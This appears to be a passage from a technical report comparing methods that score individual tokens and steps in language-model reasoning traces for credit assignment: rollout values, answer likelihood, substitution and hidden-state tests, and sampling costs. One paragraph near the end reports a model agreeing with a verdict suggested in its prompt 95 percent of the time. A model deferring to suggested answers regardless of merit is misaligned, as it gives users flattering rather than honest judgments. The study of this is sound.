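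Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, studied problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in two to six of eight attempts, and positions where its next-token prediction was especially uncertain. One would expect the largest effects there. At each position, they appended each token that had a probability of at least 1 percent and sampled 128 rollouts after it. Their baseline is the unweighted average success rate across these candidates, so an unlikely candidate counts as much as a likely one. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points in a tenth of cases.

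Even these gaps are probably larger than the true differences. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 0.5, the best and worst estimates would still differ by about 10 points by chance. Some of the variation is real, since a simple readout of the model's hidden states predicted better than chance which candidates would do well. But if a token typically changes the success rate by a few percentage points, even at the positions where the choice is most open, rollouts can identify a handful of decisive tokens and will struggle to rank the rest.

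### Counting in bits

Pang and Wang also express a token's progress as a log ratio, $\log_2 \big(V(q, o_{\le t}) / V(q, o_{<t})\big)$, which they interpret as the number of bits of information the token contributes. A rise in the success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 is one bit, and so is a rise from 0.5 to 1, though the differences are 0.01 and 0.5. Measuring in bits makes it easier to see early progress on a hard problem, when the success rate barely changes.

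Changes measured in bits are less suitable as credit because they don't average to zero. Suppose the next token takes the prefix value from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The plain changes of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, but in bits they are +0.85 and −2.32, so the average token appears harmful. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, its value falls to 0, which is an infinite loss in bits.

### Reading off the probability of the answer

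Training problems come with a known answer, so one can append the correct answer to an unfinished trace and measure the probability that the model gives it. Computing this probability, called the answer likelihood, takes one forward pass instead of dozens of rollouts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, built a training method on this idea. The model writes eight responses to a problem. In each response, the software marks the tokens at which the model was least certain what to write, and cuts the text into segments with about four marked tokens each. At the end of segment $z_k$ it appends the correct answer $a^*$ and reads the probability. The score of the segment is the change since the previous boundary:

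$$\Delta C_k = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_{\le k}) - \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_{<k})$$

Every token in the segment then gets the advantage

$$\tilde{A}_k = (R - \bar{R}) + 1.2\,\Delta C_k$$

where $R - \bar{R}$ is the response's reward minus the group mean. Suppose half the group is right, so a correct response starts with +0.5. If one of its segments lowers the likelihood of the answer from 0.6 to 0.1, that segment ends up with 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the update discourages it even though the response was correct.

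Wang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition-style problems. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with GRPO-VPS | Tokens with GRPO | Tokens with GRPO-VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.0% | 43.6% | 3,772 | 3,355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2% | 52.3% | 3,620 | 3,121 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.1% | 11.7% | 3,115 | 2,399 |

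The reduction in length is more consistent than the gain in accuracy. On the AIME 2024 competition, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 18.3 to 15.0 percent, though this may be chance because there are only 30 problems.

The method also agrees fairly well with human judgment. Wang and colleagues compared the sign of the change with human labels of individual steps as correct or incorrect, leaving out neutral ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for a 32-billion-parameter model. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of steps that were correct. If 70 percent were, a rule that called every step correct would score 0.82.

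On one benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.0 percent accuracy when trained on both parts of the signal, 68.8 percent with the outcome reward alone and 50.1 percent with the change in likelihood alone. If the change in likelihood were the same as the change in prefix value, it would already be the advantage and should have worked well alone.

The answer likelihood differs from the prefix value because it measures whether the model could give the correct answer now, rather than whether it will eventually reach it. Here is the notebook trace from the first section again, with invented likelihoods for the answer 32.

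| Text the model has just added | Prefix value | Change | Answer likelihood | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (question only) | 0.5 | | 0.10 | |
| Let me work this out. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 12 × 3 = 38. | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| No, | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| 12 × 3 = 36. | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.70 | +0.65 |
| 36 − 4 = 32. | 1.0 | +0.1 | 0.99 | +0.29 |

The prefix value gives the word "No" the most credit because it makes a correction likely. The likelihood of the answer gives it almost none, because that likelihood rises only once the corrected product is written. In general, the likelihood gives more credit for carrying out a calculation than for choosing the right one. A good plan at the start of a long proof could double the chance of success without changing the likelihood of the answer.

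### A score for every token without rollouts

Liu and colleagues found a way to approximate the prefix-value version without rollouts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, describe reasoning as a flow from the question to the answer and score each token by its "velocity":

$$v(o_t) = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid q, o_{\le t})}{p(a^* \mid q, o_{<t})} = \log \frac{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}, a^*)}{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

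In their derivation, $p(a^* \mid \cdot)$ averages over all the ways the model might continue, so the first ratio is the same quantity as Pang and Wang's bits, up to the base of the logarithm. The second ratio, which follows from Bayes' theorem, compares the token's probability when the answer is in the prompt with its probability when it isn't. If the model would write 36 with probability 0.9 when the prompt includes the answer, 32, and with probability 0.5 otherwise, the token contributes $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits. Running the model over the trace twice, once with the answer and once without, is enough to score all its tokens.

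However, a model with the answer in its prompt only approximates the probability that Bayes' theorem requires. Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model the correct answer had been provided, without including it. When they used the velocities to choose tokens, this prompt often worked as well as the one with the real answer. This is useful for new problems, whose answers are unknown. But it suggests that part of the score reflects how the model writes when explaining any known result, rather than progress toward this particular answer.

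Choosing the plausible token with the highest velocity at each position raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 40.8 to 56.7 percent without training. Following the prompted model without subtracting the unprompted one gave 46.2 percent, so about a third of the gain came from the prompt alone.

The training version discards most of this detail. It rewards a response with the sum of its velocities. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the log-likelihood of the answer after the whole trace minus the log-likelihood before it. The starting term is the same for every response to a question, so it drops out when GRPO compares them, leaving a single number for each response. A second term in the gradient gives tokens different weights, but token $k$ of $T$ gets $(k-1)/T$, because it helps determine the likelihood at each of the $k-1$ prefixes before it. Token 251 in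 a trace of 500 therefore gets a weight of 0.5, whether it is filler or the decisive product. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO on hard competition problems, with shorter traces, but the method cannot distinguish useful tokens from useless ones with weights that depend only on position.

### Comparing with a reference solution

The likelihood of the answer gives little information about the early steps of a long argument. For questions with free-text answers, *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the likelihood of the remaining text of a good solution. The model is given the question and its correct answer and writes several solutions. The solution that makes the correct answer most likely becomes the reference. The method then divides each ordinary response into steps of equal length and, after each step, measures the probability of every possible ending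 of the reference solution.

Some endings are likely whatever comes before them, just because they are common phrases. Zhong and colleagues correct for this by masking the response so far and subtracting the log-probability that the ending gets without it. With $p_i$ for the text up to step $i$ and $s_t$ for the reference from its step $t$ onward, the score is

$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

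The maximum lets a response reach the same point as the reference in fewer or more steps. The last step instead gets the log-likelihood of the correct answer.

Zhong and colleagues describe the score as the information gained from step $i$, but the baseline masks everything up to and including that step. If the first step is excellent and the second is filler, the second still gets a high score because its score includes the first step's contribution. Isolating a step would require subtracting the score of the previous prefix, as GRPO-VPS does. P2S also merges the step scores into one reward per response, with more weight on later steps, and uses this reward only when no response in the group is correct. It therefore lets GRPO learn from questions on which every attempt failed, but does not assign finer credit within a response.

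On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic and sorting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with P2S averaged 70.7 percent across three automatic judges, compared with 68.4 percent for the same training without the step scores. On medical questions, the figures were 24.3 and 22.4 percent. The gain on DROP depended on how the reference solution was chosen. When Zhong and colleagues picked it at random from the candidates, the result fell to 66.2 percent, lower than without step scores.

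### A token without its trace

All these scores measure the effect of a piece of text given everything written before it. "A token's own contribution" could also mean the token's effect by itself. This can be measured by giving the model the question and the token, without the rest of the trace, and comparing the success rate with that of the question alone. For the two-token trace in the last section, this was $f(\{a\}) - f(\varnothing)$, the first of the two differences that the Shapley value averages.

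For most tokens the result would mean very little. One of Ko and colleagues' cliffs is the token "7", in a problem that asks for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of 1,092. The model factorizes 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 where the 3 belongs, and answers 22 instead of 25. The 7 makes most continuations fail in that position, but it would have been correct one place later, because 7 is a factor of 1,092. If we put a bare 7 after the question, the model might treat it as a hint, a proposed answer or a typing error, and the success rate would reflect how the model handles odd prompts.

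The smallest unit that can stand alone is one that makes a claim, such as "12 × 3 = 36" or the full factorization, so a standalone test has to use spans or steps. All the tokens in a span then share one score, and a span that contains both a mistake and its correction may look harmless. It is therefore reasonable to score single tokens only in context and to use the standalone test only for complete statements.

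Even then, a reward for standalone sufficiency would favor stating the answer over working it out. A sentence like "The answer is 32" scores highest on its own, since the model only has to copy it. The change in prefix value gives that sentence very little credit if the calculation before it was already right.

### Where the measures disagree

Models often state an answer early and then check it. Suppose the correct answer is 32 and a trace opens with "It's probably 32. Let me check." The likelihood of 32 jumps at once, and the check that follows scores about zero. If the trace opens with 31 instead, the likelihood of 32 drops sharply, and the check gets a lot of credit for raising it again. The credit for checking therefore depends on whether the first guess was right. The prefix value changes less in both cases because it already includes the chance that the model will check and correct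 itself.

Ko and colleagues report a 4-billion-parameter model's trace on a competition problem in which the prefix value dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither drop came where the model wrote the miscalculated number, 443. After the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, the value rose to 0.80, and the final answer was correct. About a third of the traces with a cliff, or sharp drop in value, recovered this way. A measure based on the likelihood of the answer would probably have put the gain later, at the corrected number. Neither measure reliably detects mistakes, because the prefix value can fall before the error appears and the likelihood can stay low through correct reasoning.

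Wording affects the likelihood of the correct answer but not the result of a rollout, because the checker judges a finished answer. The phrase "The final answer is" makes any number more likely to come next, including the right one, without bringing the model closer to solving the problem. A trace that works in decimals may lower the probability of the string "1/2" although the checker would accept 0.5. Subtracting the likelihood at the previous boundary doesn't help, since the wording has changed in between. Zhong and colleagues' masked baseline removes the probability that a passage would have had anyway, but not the boost it gets from a response that happens to use the same vocabulary. Comparing the correct answer with a wrong one in the same format would be a better control. If the correct answer is 32, "The final answer is" also raises the probability of 31, while "12 × 3 = 36" should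 raise only that of 32.

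## How can one test whether the answer depends on a token?

The scores in the last section measure what a token adds to the text before it. A necessity score instead measures how changing one token in a finished trace affects the answer or its probability. The result depends on how the token is changed and, often more, on whether the text after it stays the same.

### Four ways to change a token

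A trace that solves the notebook problem without detours might read "12 × 3 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32." To test the first 36, one can delete it and close the gap, mask it with a placeholder such as a blank, or substitute another token, usually one to which the model gave a high probability at that position, such as 38. The fourth method intervenes inside the model. As a model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which later positions can use. Setting this list to zero removes the token's contribution but leaves the token in the text.

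All four methods change more than they are meant to. A calculation with a hole or a placeholder in it is unlike most of what the model saw in training, so a different answer may be a sign of confusion. A substitute keeps the text readable, but it adds a false statement as well as removing a true one, and a different substitute might give a different result. A hidden state of zeros isn't a neutral blank either, because the model does not produce such states in normal use. (Some training methods described later turn span masking into a reward signal, and the developers of one of them, OAR, used substitution to check its scores.)

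The results of these tests can be hard to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence of reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88 percent of the sentences were necessary in this sense on five of six tasks, and at most 2 percent were enough by themselves. The paper takes this as evidence of genuine step-by-step reasoning. But o4-mini can presumably solve many of these problems without help, so its answers may have changed because the gap in the text misled it, not because it lacked the missing information.

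### Keeping or rewriting the text after the token

A fixed suffix is the original text after the changed token. The experimenter usually compares the answer likelihood before and after the change. If $\tilde{o}_t$ is whatever takes the token's place, the necessity score is

$$N_{\text{fixed}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, o) - \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, o_{<t}, \tilde{o}_t, o_{>t})$$

A regenerated suffix is new text that the model writes after the change. The score is then a difference between two success rates:

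$$N_{\text{regen}} = V(q, o_{\le t}) - V(q, o_{<t}, \tilde{o}_t)$$

Suppose the first 36 becomes 38. With a fixed suffix, the trace reads "12 × 3 = 38. 36 − 4 = 32," and the model will probably still answer 32, because that result is still in the last line. The score is close to zero. With a regenerated suffix, the model probably continues with "38 − 4 = 34," and the score is high. But a model that checks its work might write "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36" and correct the error, making the score low again.

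Keeping the suffix fixed measures the token's direct effect on the answer, given the text the model wrote after it. Regenerating the suffix measures the total effect, which includes the token's influence on the later text. A reasoning token presumably has most of its effect through that later text.

| Change | Fixed suffix | Regenerated suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Can the model get the answer from the remaining text? | How often does the model succeed from the prefix alone? It may write the same token again. |
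| Masking | The same, but the model can see that something is missing | Can the model fill the gap or work around it? |
| Substitution | Does the answer follow the new token or the later text that contradicts it? | What would have happened if the model had written the alternative? |
| Zeroing the hidden state | How much does the answer draw directly on this position? | What would the model write if it could not draw on this position? |

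If the text after the edited step is kept fixed, the choice of intervention may not matter much. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried four interventions on single reasoning steps, including deletion, and left the rest of each trace intact. The four gave highly correlated results for every model and dataset. The paper lists this among its negative results and attributes it to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps even after losing an important one.

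Redundancy also makes it risky to conclude that a step is useless when removing it doesn't change the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal effect on the answer and classes steps that score below 0.005 as potentially decorative. About 35 percent of the steps written by the model Kimi-K2.6 fall in this class. Most decorative steps are intermediate calculations, and some are self-checks. The paper concludes that finding the steps that matter requires considering both sufficiency and necessity.

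### When the model writes the same thing again

Deleting a token and regenerating the suffix means sampling again from the prefix before it. The model may then write the same token again. Comparing success rates with and without the token gives $V(q, o_{\le t}) - V(q, o_{<t})$, which is the sufficiency score from the last section. To get a different score, the experimenter has to stop the model from repeating the token.

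The two scores have a simple relationship. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes the token, $V_{\text{keep}}$ the success rate after it, and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average success rate when the model writes something else. The value of the prefix before the token is $p V_{\text{keep}} + (1-p) V_{\text{other}}$, so

$$V_{\text{keep}} - V(q, o_{<t}) = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

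The left side is the advantage, and the bracket on the right is the necessity score. This is why the minus sign in the discount example had a necessity score of 0.95 against the plus sign but an advantage of less than 0.01. The two scores nearly agree on tokens the model was unlikely to write and differ most on tokens it was almost certain to write.

With longer units of text, it is not enough to ban the exact wording, because the model can say the same thing in other words. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with sentences and filtered out the paraphrases. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and generated one correct and one wrong trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they sampled 100 rollouts from just before it and 100 from just after it. From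 the first set, they kept only rollouts whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the original sentence, $T$ its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ the final answers with and without it. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are the same.

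By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt and went back. Sentences in which it carried out calculations mattered less. Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older method, which interrupts the model before and after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That method ranked the calculations highest. The prefix value and the answer likelihood in the last section differ in the same way.

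In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which overlooks a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19. The success rate rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer there does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet calculated anything.

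The same traces allow a comparison of the two kinds of suffix. In a separate test, the researchers kept the text fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They compared these effects with the effects of one sentence on another in the rollouts. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given that the rollouts are noisy and the two methods measure different causal quantities. It is still too low for one method to replace the other.

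*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the model is nearly certain what to write, the filter removes almost every rollout. If 95 of 100 rollouts begin with a paraphrase of the original sentence, the estimate rests on the other five. Necessity differs most from the advantage in these cases, so the extra information is hardest to obtain where it would be most useful. Du and colleagues also object that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model toward the right answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Credit assignment requires knowing the direction, so a plain difference in success rates would be the better choice.

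A model can also leave out a sentence at first and write it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the sentence's content appears nowhere in the rest of the reasoning, and only then measure the sentence's effect on the answer. They call the number of resamples needed to remove the content the sentence's resilience. They also found that, in decision-making tasks, edits made by hand had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives the model had written. This is a reason to draw substitutes from the model's own distribution, although there are few good ones when the model is almost certain of one token.

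### Swapping single tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, an early study of single tokens, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked at the causes of wrong answers. They took 100 wrong traces from each of two sets of mathematics problems and sampled 64 rollouts after every token. They called a token critical if none of its rollouts succeeded and fewer than 5 percent succeeded after each later token. They found such a token in 199 of the 200 traces, and in the remaining trace they found one that met only the first condition. This is partly to be expected, because the success rate has to reach zero somewhere in a trace that ends wrongly.

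The substitution test is more informative. The researchers went back to the critical token, banned it and let the model choose another. A single attempt then succeeded about 30 percent of the time, compared with zero when the token stayed, and at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for over 90 percent of the problems. In one trace, replacing the critical token "owed" with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. The token was therefore necessary for the failure in many continuations. It often wasn't the error itself, since human annotators had marked a different token as the mistake in 65 percent of the grade-school traces and 87 percent of the harder ones.

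*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests tokens by substitution. Its method, Critical Token Fine-Tuning, starts from correct solutions that the model writes by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At each position, the method substitutes the second most likely token and lets the model finish greedily, then does the same with the third. A token counts as critical only if both substitutions lead to a wrong answer.

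Greedy decoding avoids the counterfactual puzzle from earlier in this report. With no randomness, each alternative token leads to exactly one continuation, so one run shows whether the answer would have been wrong. But that run doesn't show how often the model would succeed if it sampled. The greedy continuation after a substitute token may fail even if 60 percent of sampled continuations would succeed, and the test then overstates how much the original token matters when the model samples.

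Between 6.7 and 11.6 percent of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Numbers made up over 80 percent of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and over half for Llama3.1-8B. This may be partly due to the choice of alternatives. Where the model writes a number, its second and third choices are often wrong numbers, but where it writes "calculate", they may be "determine" and "find". On Qwen2.5-7B, the model was about equally confident in critical tokens, which had an average probability of 0.905, and in the others, which had 0.904.

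The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions to grade-school problems, using only the critical tokens as targets. In this supervised training, the model learns to imitate a given text and receives no reward. The table compares average accuracy on eleven mathematics benchmarks after training on the critical tokens and after training on an equal number of high-entropy tokens.

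| Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

A looser definition, which counted a token as critical if just one substitute failed, lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 59.2 to 57.2 percent. Training two other Qwen models on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions and critical tokens gave better results than training them on all the tokens of those solutions, but worse results than using each model's own critical tokens. As the definitions imply, whether a token is necessary depends on which model continues from the altered text.

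The causal test picks out something that a simple rule about numbers would miss, at least for some models. Llama3.1-8B did much worse when trained only on the numbers in its solutions, critical or not, than when trained on all tokens or on critical tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on numbers gave an accuracy between those of the other two methods, so much of the benefit for that model may come from the numbers.

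### Pruning steps by necessity

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted Pearl's three probabilities to whole reasoning steps. They define sufficiency for the entire trace $S$, as the probability that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. Necessity belongs to a single step $s_t$. It is the probability that a correct answer would have been wrong if a corrupted step $\bar{s}_t$ had taken its place and the model had written the following steps afresh. With $S'$ for the altered trace, the combined score is

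$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = P(A_S = y,\; A_{S'} \ne y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The researchers give two ways to calculate this. The first assumes exogeneity and monotonicity, under which PNS is the difference between the two success rates. The second does without monotonicity but requires that the original trace always leads to the correct answer. In that case,

$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = 1 - P(A = y \mid do(S'))$$

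where $do(S')$ means that the experimenter imposes the altered trace. This agrees with Tian and Pearl's general bounds, whose upper and lower limits meet when the success rate with the cause in place is 1.

The pruning algorithm uses the second formula and works as follows.

1. Check whether the original trace gives the known correct answer. If it does, treat its sufficiency as 1. If it doesn't, stop.
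2. Take the first step, remove it together with everything after it, and have a model write an alternative that differs in meaning.
3. Have the model finish the solution from there $k$ times.
4. Have a validation model score each new solution between 0 and 1. The step's PNS is 1 minus the average score.
5. Keep the step if its PNS is above a threshold, and drop it otherwise. Then move on to the next step.

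Sufficiency is a yes-or-no check on the whole trace, so individual steps don't get their own sufficiency scores. Only necessity distinguishes one step from another. The validation model's scores reflect coherence and logic as well as the answer, so they are not quite the probability in the formula.

A more serious difficulty is that the test compares an original trace that is already finished and correct with an altered one that still has to be completed. A filler step can therefore look necessary, like the filler word that got a PN of 0.5 under independent resampling. Early steps will tend to look necessary on hard problems, and most steps will look dispensable on easy ones. Comparing the altered trace with fresh continuations of the original step would avoid this.

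The results fit that pattern, but they have another possible explanation. The table shows traces from Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct before and after pruning. Yu and colleagues report lengths in tokens, but their "tokens" are strings separated by spaces, which are closer to words.

| Test | Length | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 113.8 → 26.6 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
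| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 → 90.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 281.8 → 169.4 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 531.3 → 522.7 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

Pruning shortened the grade-school traces by three quarters and the competition traces hardly at all. But the algorithm prunes only correct traces, which made up just 16.7 percent of the competition traces.

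Pruning cannot explain the rise in accuracy, because the algorithm prunes only traces that are already correct. The gain may come from an earlier stage that Yu and colleagues describe, which improves the sufficiency of the whole trace. The procedure also uses the known answer, so 97.0 percent describes the quality of a set of edited solutions, not a model's accuracy on new questions. Some of the shortening may come from an instruction in the rollout prompt to write only mathematical expressions and no summaries. Any rollout text in the final trace would be shorter because of that instruction, even without pruning.

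To test whether models could learn from these pruned traces, the researchers fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 of them, again by imitation and without a reward. On MATH-500, responses became 21 to 41 percent shorter and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 7.1 points over the original models. Fine-tuning on the unpruned versions raised one model's accuracy more than the pruned traces did (81.6 percent against 78.2) but lowered another's from 85.8 to 59.8 percent. People had also checked every trace for necessity, brevity and quality, so the gains can't be attributed to the causal score alone.

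### Removing or supplying a hidden state

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, measured both scores for single tokens inside the model. Their method is called MIST, and its purpose is to shorten traces. For necessity, it sets the token's hidden state $h_i$ to zero, keeps the rest of the trace, and measures the drop in the answer's log-likelihood. For sufficiency, it runs the model on the question alone, copies the token's hidden state into the last position, and measures the rise:

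$$\phi_i = \log p(a^* \mid q, o) - \log p(a^* \mid q, o \text{ with } h_i = 0)$$

$$\psi_i = \log p(a^* \mid q \text{ with } h_i \text{ copied in}) - \log p(a^* \mid q)$$

The two scores were almost unrelated. On 100 mathematics traces with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their average rank correlation was −0.07. Of the top 30 percent of tokens by one score, 28 percent were also in the top 30 percent by the other, about what two random rankings would give. This is the clearest evidence so far that a second score can add information. It does so here because one score uses the full trace as its baseline and the other uses no trace.

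Copying in a hidden state also avoids the problem of the bare "7" from the last section, because the state reflects how the token was used. But a hidden state can contain information from all the text before it, so a high sufficiency score may be due to earlier tokens. In an example about a purchase, the score favored words about buying and spending, along with the currency and equality signs. A word such as "spends" can't give the amount by itself, but the hidden state may already contain the result by the time the model reaches that word.

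Testing every token separately would take one run of the model per token, so Zhao and colleagues approximate. The gradient of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to $h_i$ gives the effect of a small change in the hidden state. Multiplying it by the state itself extrapolates to the effect of removing it altogether:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \big\langle \nabla_{h_i} \log p(a^* \mid q, o),\; h_i \big\rangle$$

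One backward pass gives this value for all tokens and layers, and a second does the same for sufficiency. The method then gives more weight to layers that push the model toward the answer. The top 30 percent of tokens by the approximation matched 72 percent of those chosen by the exact intervention for necessity and 68 percent for sufficiency. Both figures are far above chance, but the two selections still differ on more than a quarter of their tokens.

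The researchers kept the tokens with the highest combined score and fine-tuned models to imitate the shortened traces. This shortened Qwen2.5-7B's responses to grade-school problems by 21.3 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. TokenSkip, which scores tokens with a separate model, shortened responses by 20.0 percent and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Sufficiency and necessity both helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, keeping half of the tokens gave 45.0 percent accuracy with the combined score and 37.5 percent with sufficiency alone. Keeping 80 percent gave 49.6 percent accuracy with the combined score and 46.2 percent with necessity alone.

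### Necessary to the argument but worth nothing to the model

A reasoning step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that evaluates a long logical expression and reaches the correct answer from any point in its trace. A step that evaluates part of the expression is logically necessary, because the answer might have been wrong if the model had written something substantively different there. But resampling from before the step succeeds as often as resampling from after it, so the step's advantage is zero.

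The formula with $1-p$ shows two ways this can happen. The model may be almost certain to write the step, so that $p$ is close to 1. The step is then necessary under a test that bans it. Or the model may recover from whatever it writes instead, so that $V_{\text{other}}$ is as high as $V_{\text{keep}}$. The step is then not necessary under any test that regenerates the suffix, although the trace as written may still rely on it.

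Du and colleagues accept the zero because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model's success. This seems right for a policy gradient, which gains little from encouraging a step that the model would have written anyway or could have done without. Using the zero to shorten traces would be a mistake, because deleting every step with zero advantage could remove the whole calculation.

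To find out how common important steps are, the researchers sampled 50 rollouts at each step of traces by small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems. They measured the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer, right or wrong. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent certain that it changed this chance by more than 0.1. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8 percent of steps were consequential with its long-form thinking mode off, and the share was lower with it on.

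With thinking on, the chance of a correct answer was high from the first step to the last in 61 percent of responses, compared with 24 percent with thinking off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That conclusion is too strong. Their own example of the logical expression shows that a high chance of a correct answer at the start does not mean the model could answer without reasoning.

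In another experiment, the model judged 100 stories about everyday moral conflicts. When the prompt didn't suggest a verdict, 58 percent of the model's traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt did suggest one, the model agreed with it 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of the traces contained a consequential step, because the suggestion had largely determined the answer before any reasoning began.

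The study's main question was whether one can recognize consequential steps by reading them. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Du and colleagues asked language models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the importance of each step. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model scored about a ninth of the highest score that noise in the rollouts allows.

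Fine-tuning models for this task helped mostly on responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the stronger fine-tuned models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were actually consequential in responses that ended wrongly, compared with only 8 to 16 percent in responses that ended correctly. The higher figure may overstate the models' ability, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot without understanding the reasoning.

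## How many samples does a reliable score need, and what does it cost?

Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step, and Ko and colleagues sampled 64 at each token. Whether that is enough depends on how small an effect one wants to detect. Each rollout from a prefix succeeds with probability $V$, so the average of $n$ rollouts has variance $V(1-V)/n$. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes, this variance is largest when $V$ is 0.5. A score subtracts one average from another, and the two variances add. Near a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the score is therefore

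$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 32 rollouts on each side, the standard error is 0.125, which is too large to reliably detect a token that raises the success rate by 0.05. An effect $\Delta$ is two standard errors from zero when each side has $2/\Delta^2$ rollouts, which is 800 for an effect of 0.05.

If the true effect is exactly 0.05, an estimate from 800 rollouts exceeds two standard errors only half the time. Raising that to four times in five takes about 1,600 rollouts. The two-standard-error threshold is also lenient, because a trace with 1,000 tokens that have no effect would still produce about 45 apparent effects by chance.

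### The bill for one trace

Scoring every token in a 1,000-token trace this way requires sampling rollouts from every prefix. Each estimate is used twice, as the value after one token and the value before the next, so an estimate that is too high by chance adds credit to the first token and subtracts the same amount from the second. A rollout adds about 500 more tokens on average, because the starting points are spread evenly across the trace.

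| Effect to detect | Rollouts per prefix | Generated tokens for one trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 25 million |
| 0.1 | 200 | 100 million |
| 0.05 | 800 | 400 million |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10 billion |

At 800 rollouts per prefix, scoring the trace takes 400,000 times as many tokens as writing it did.

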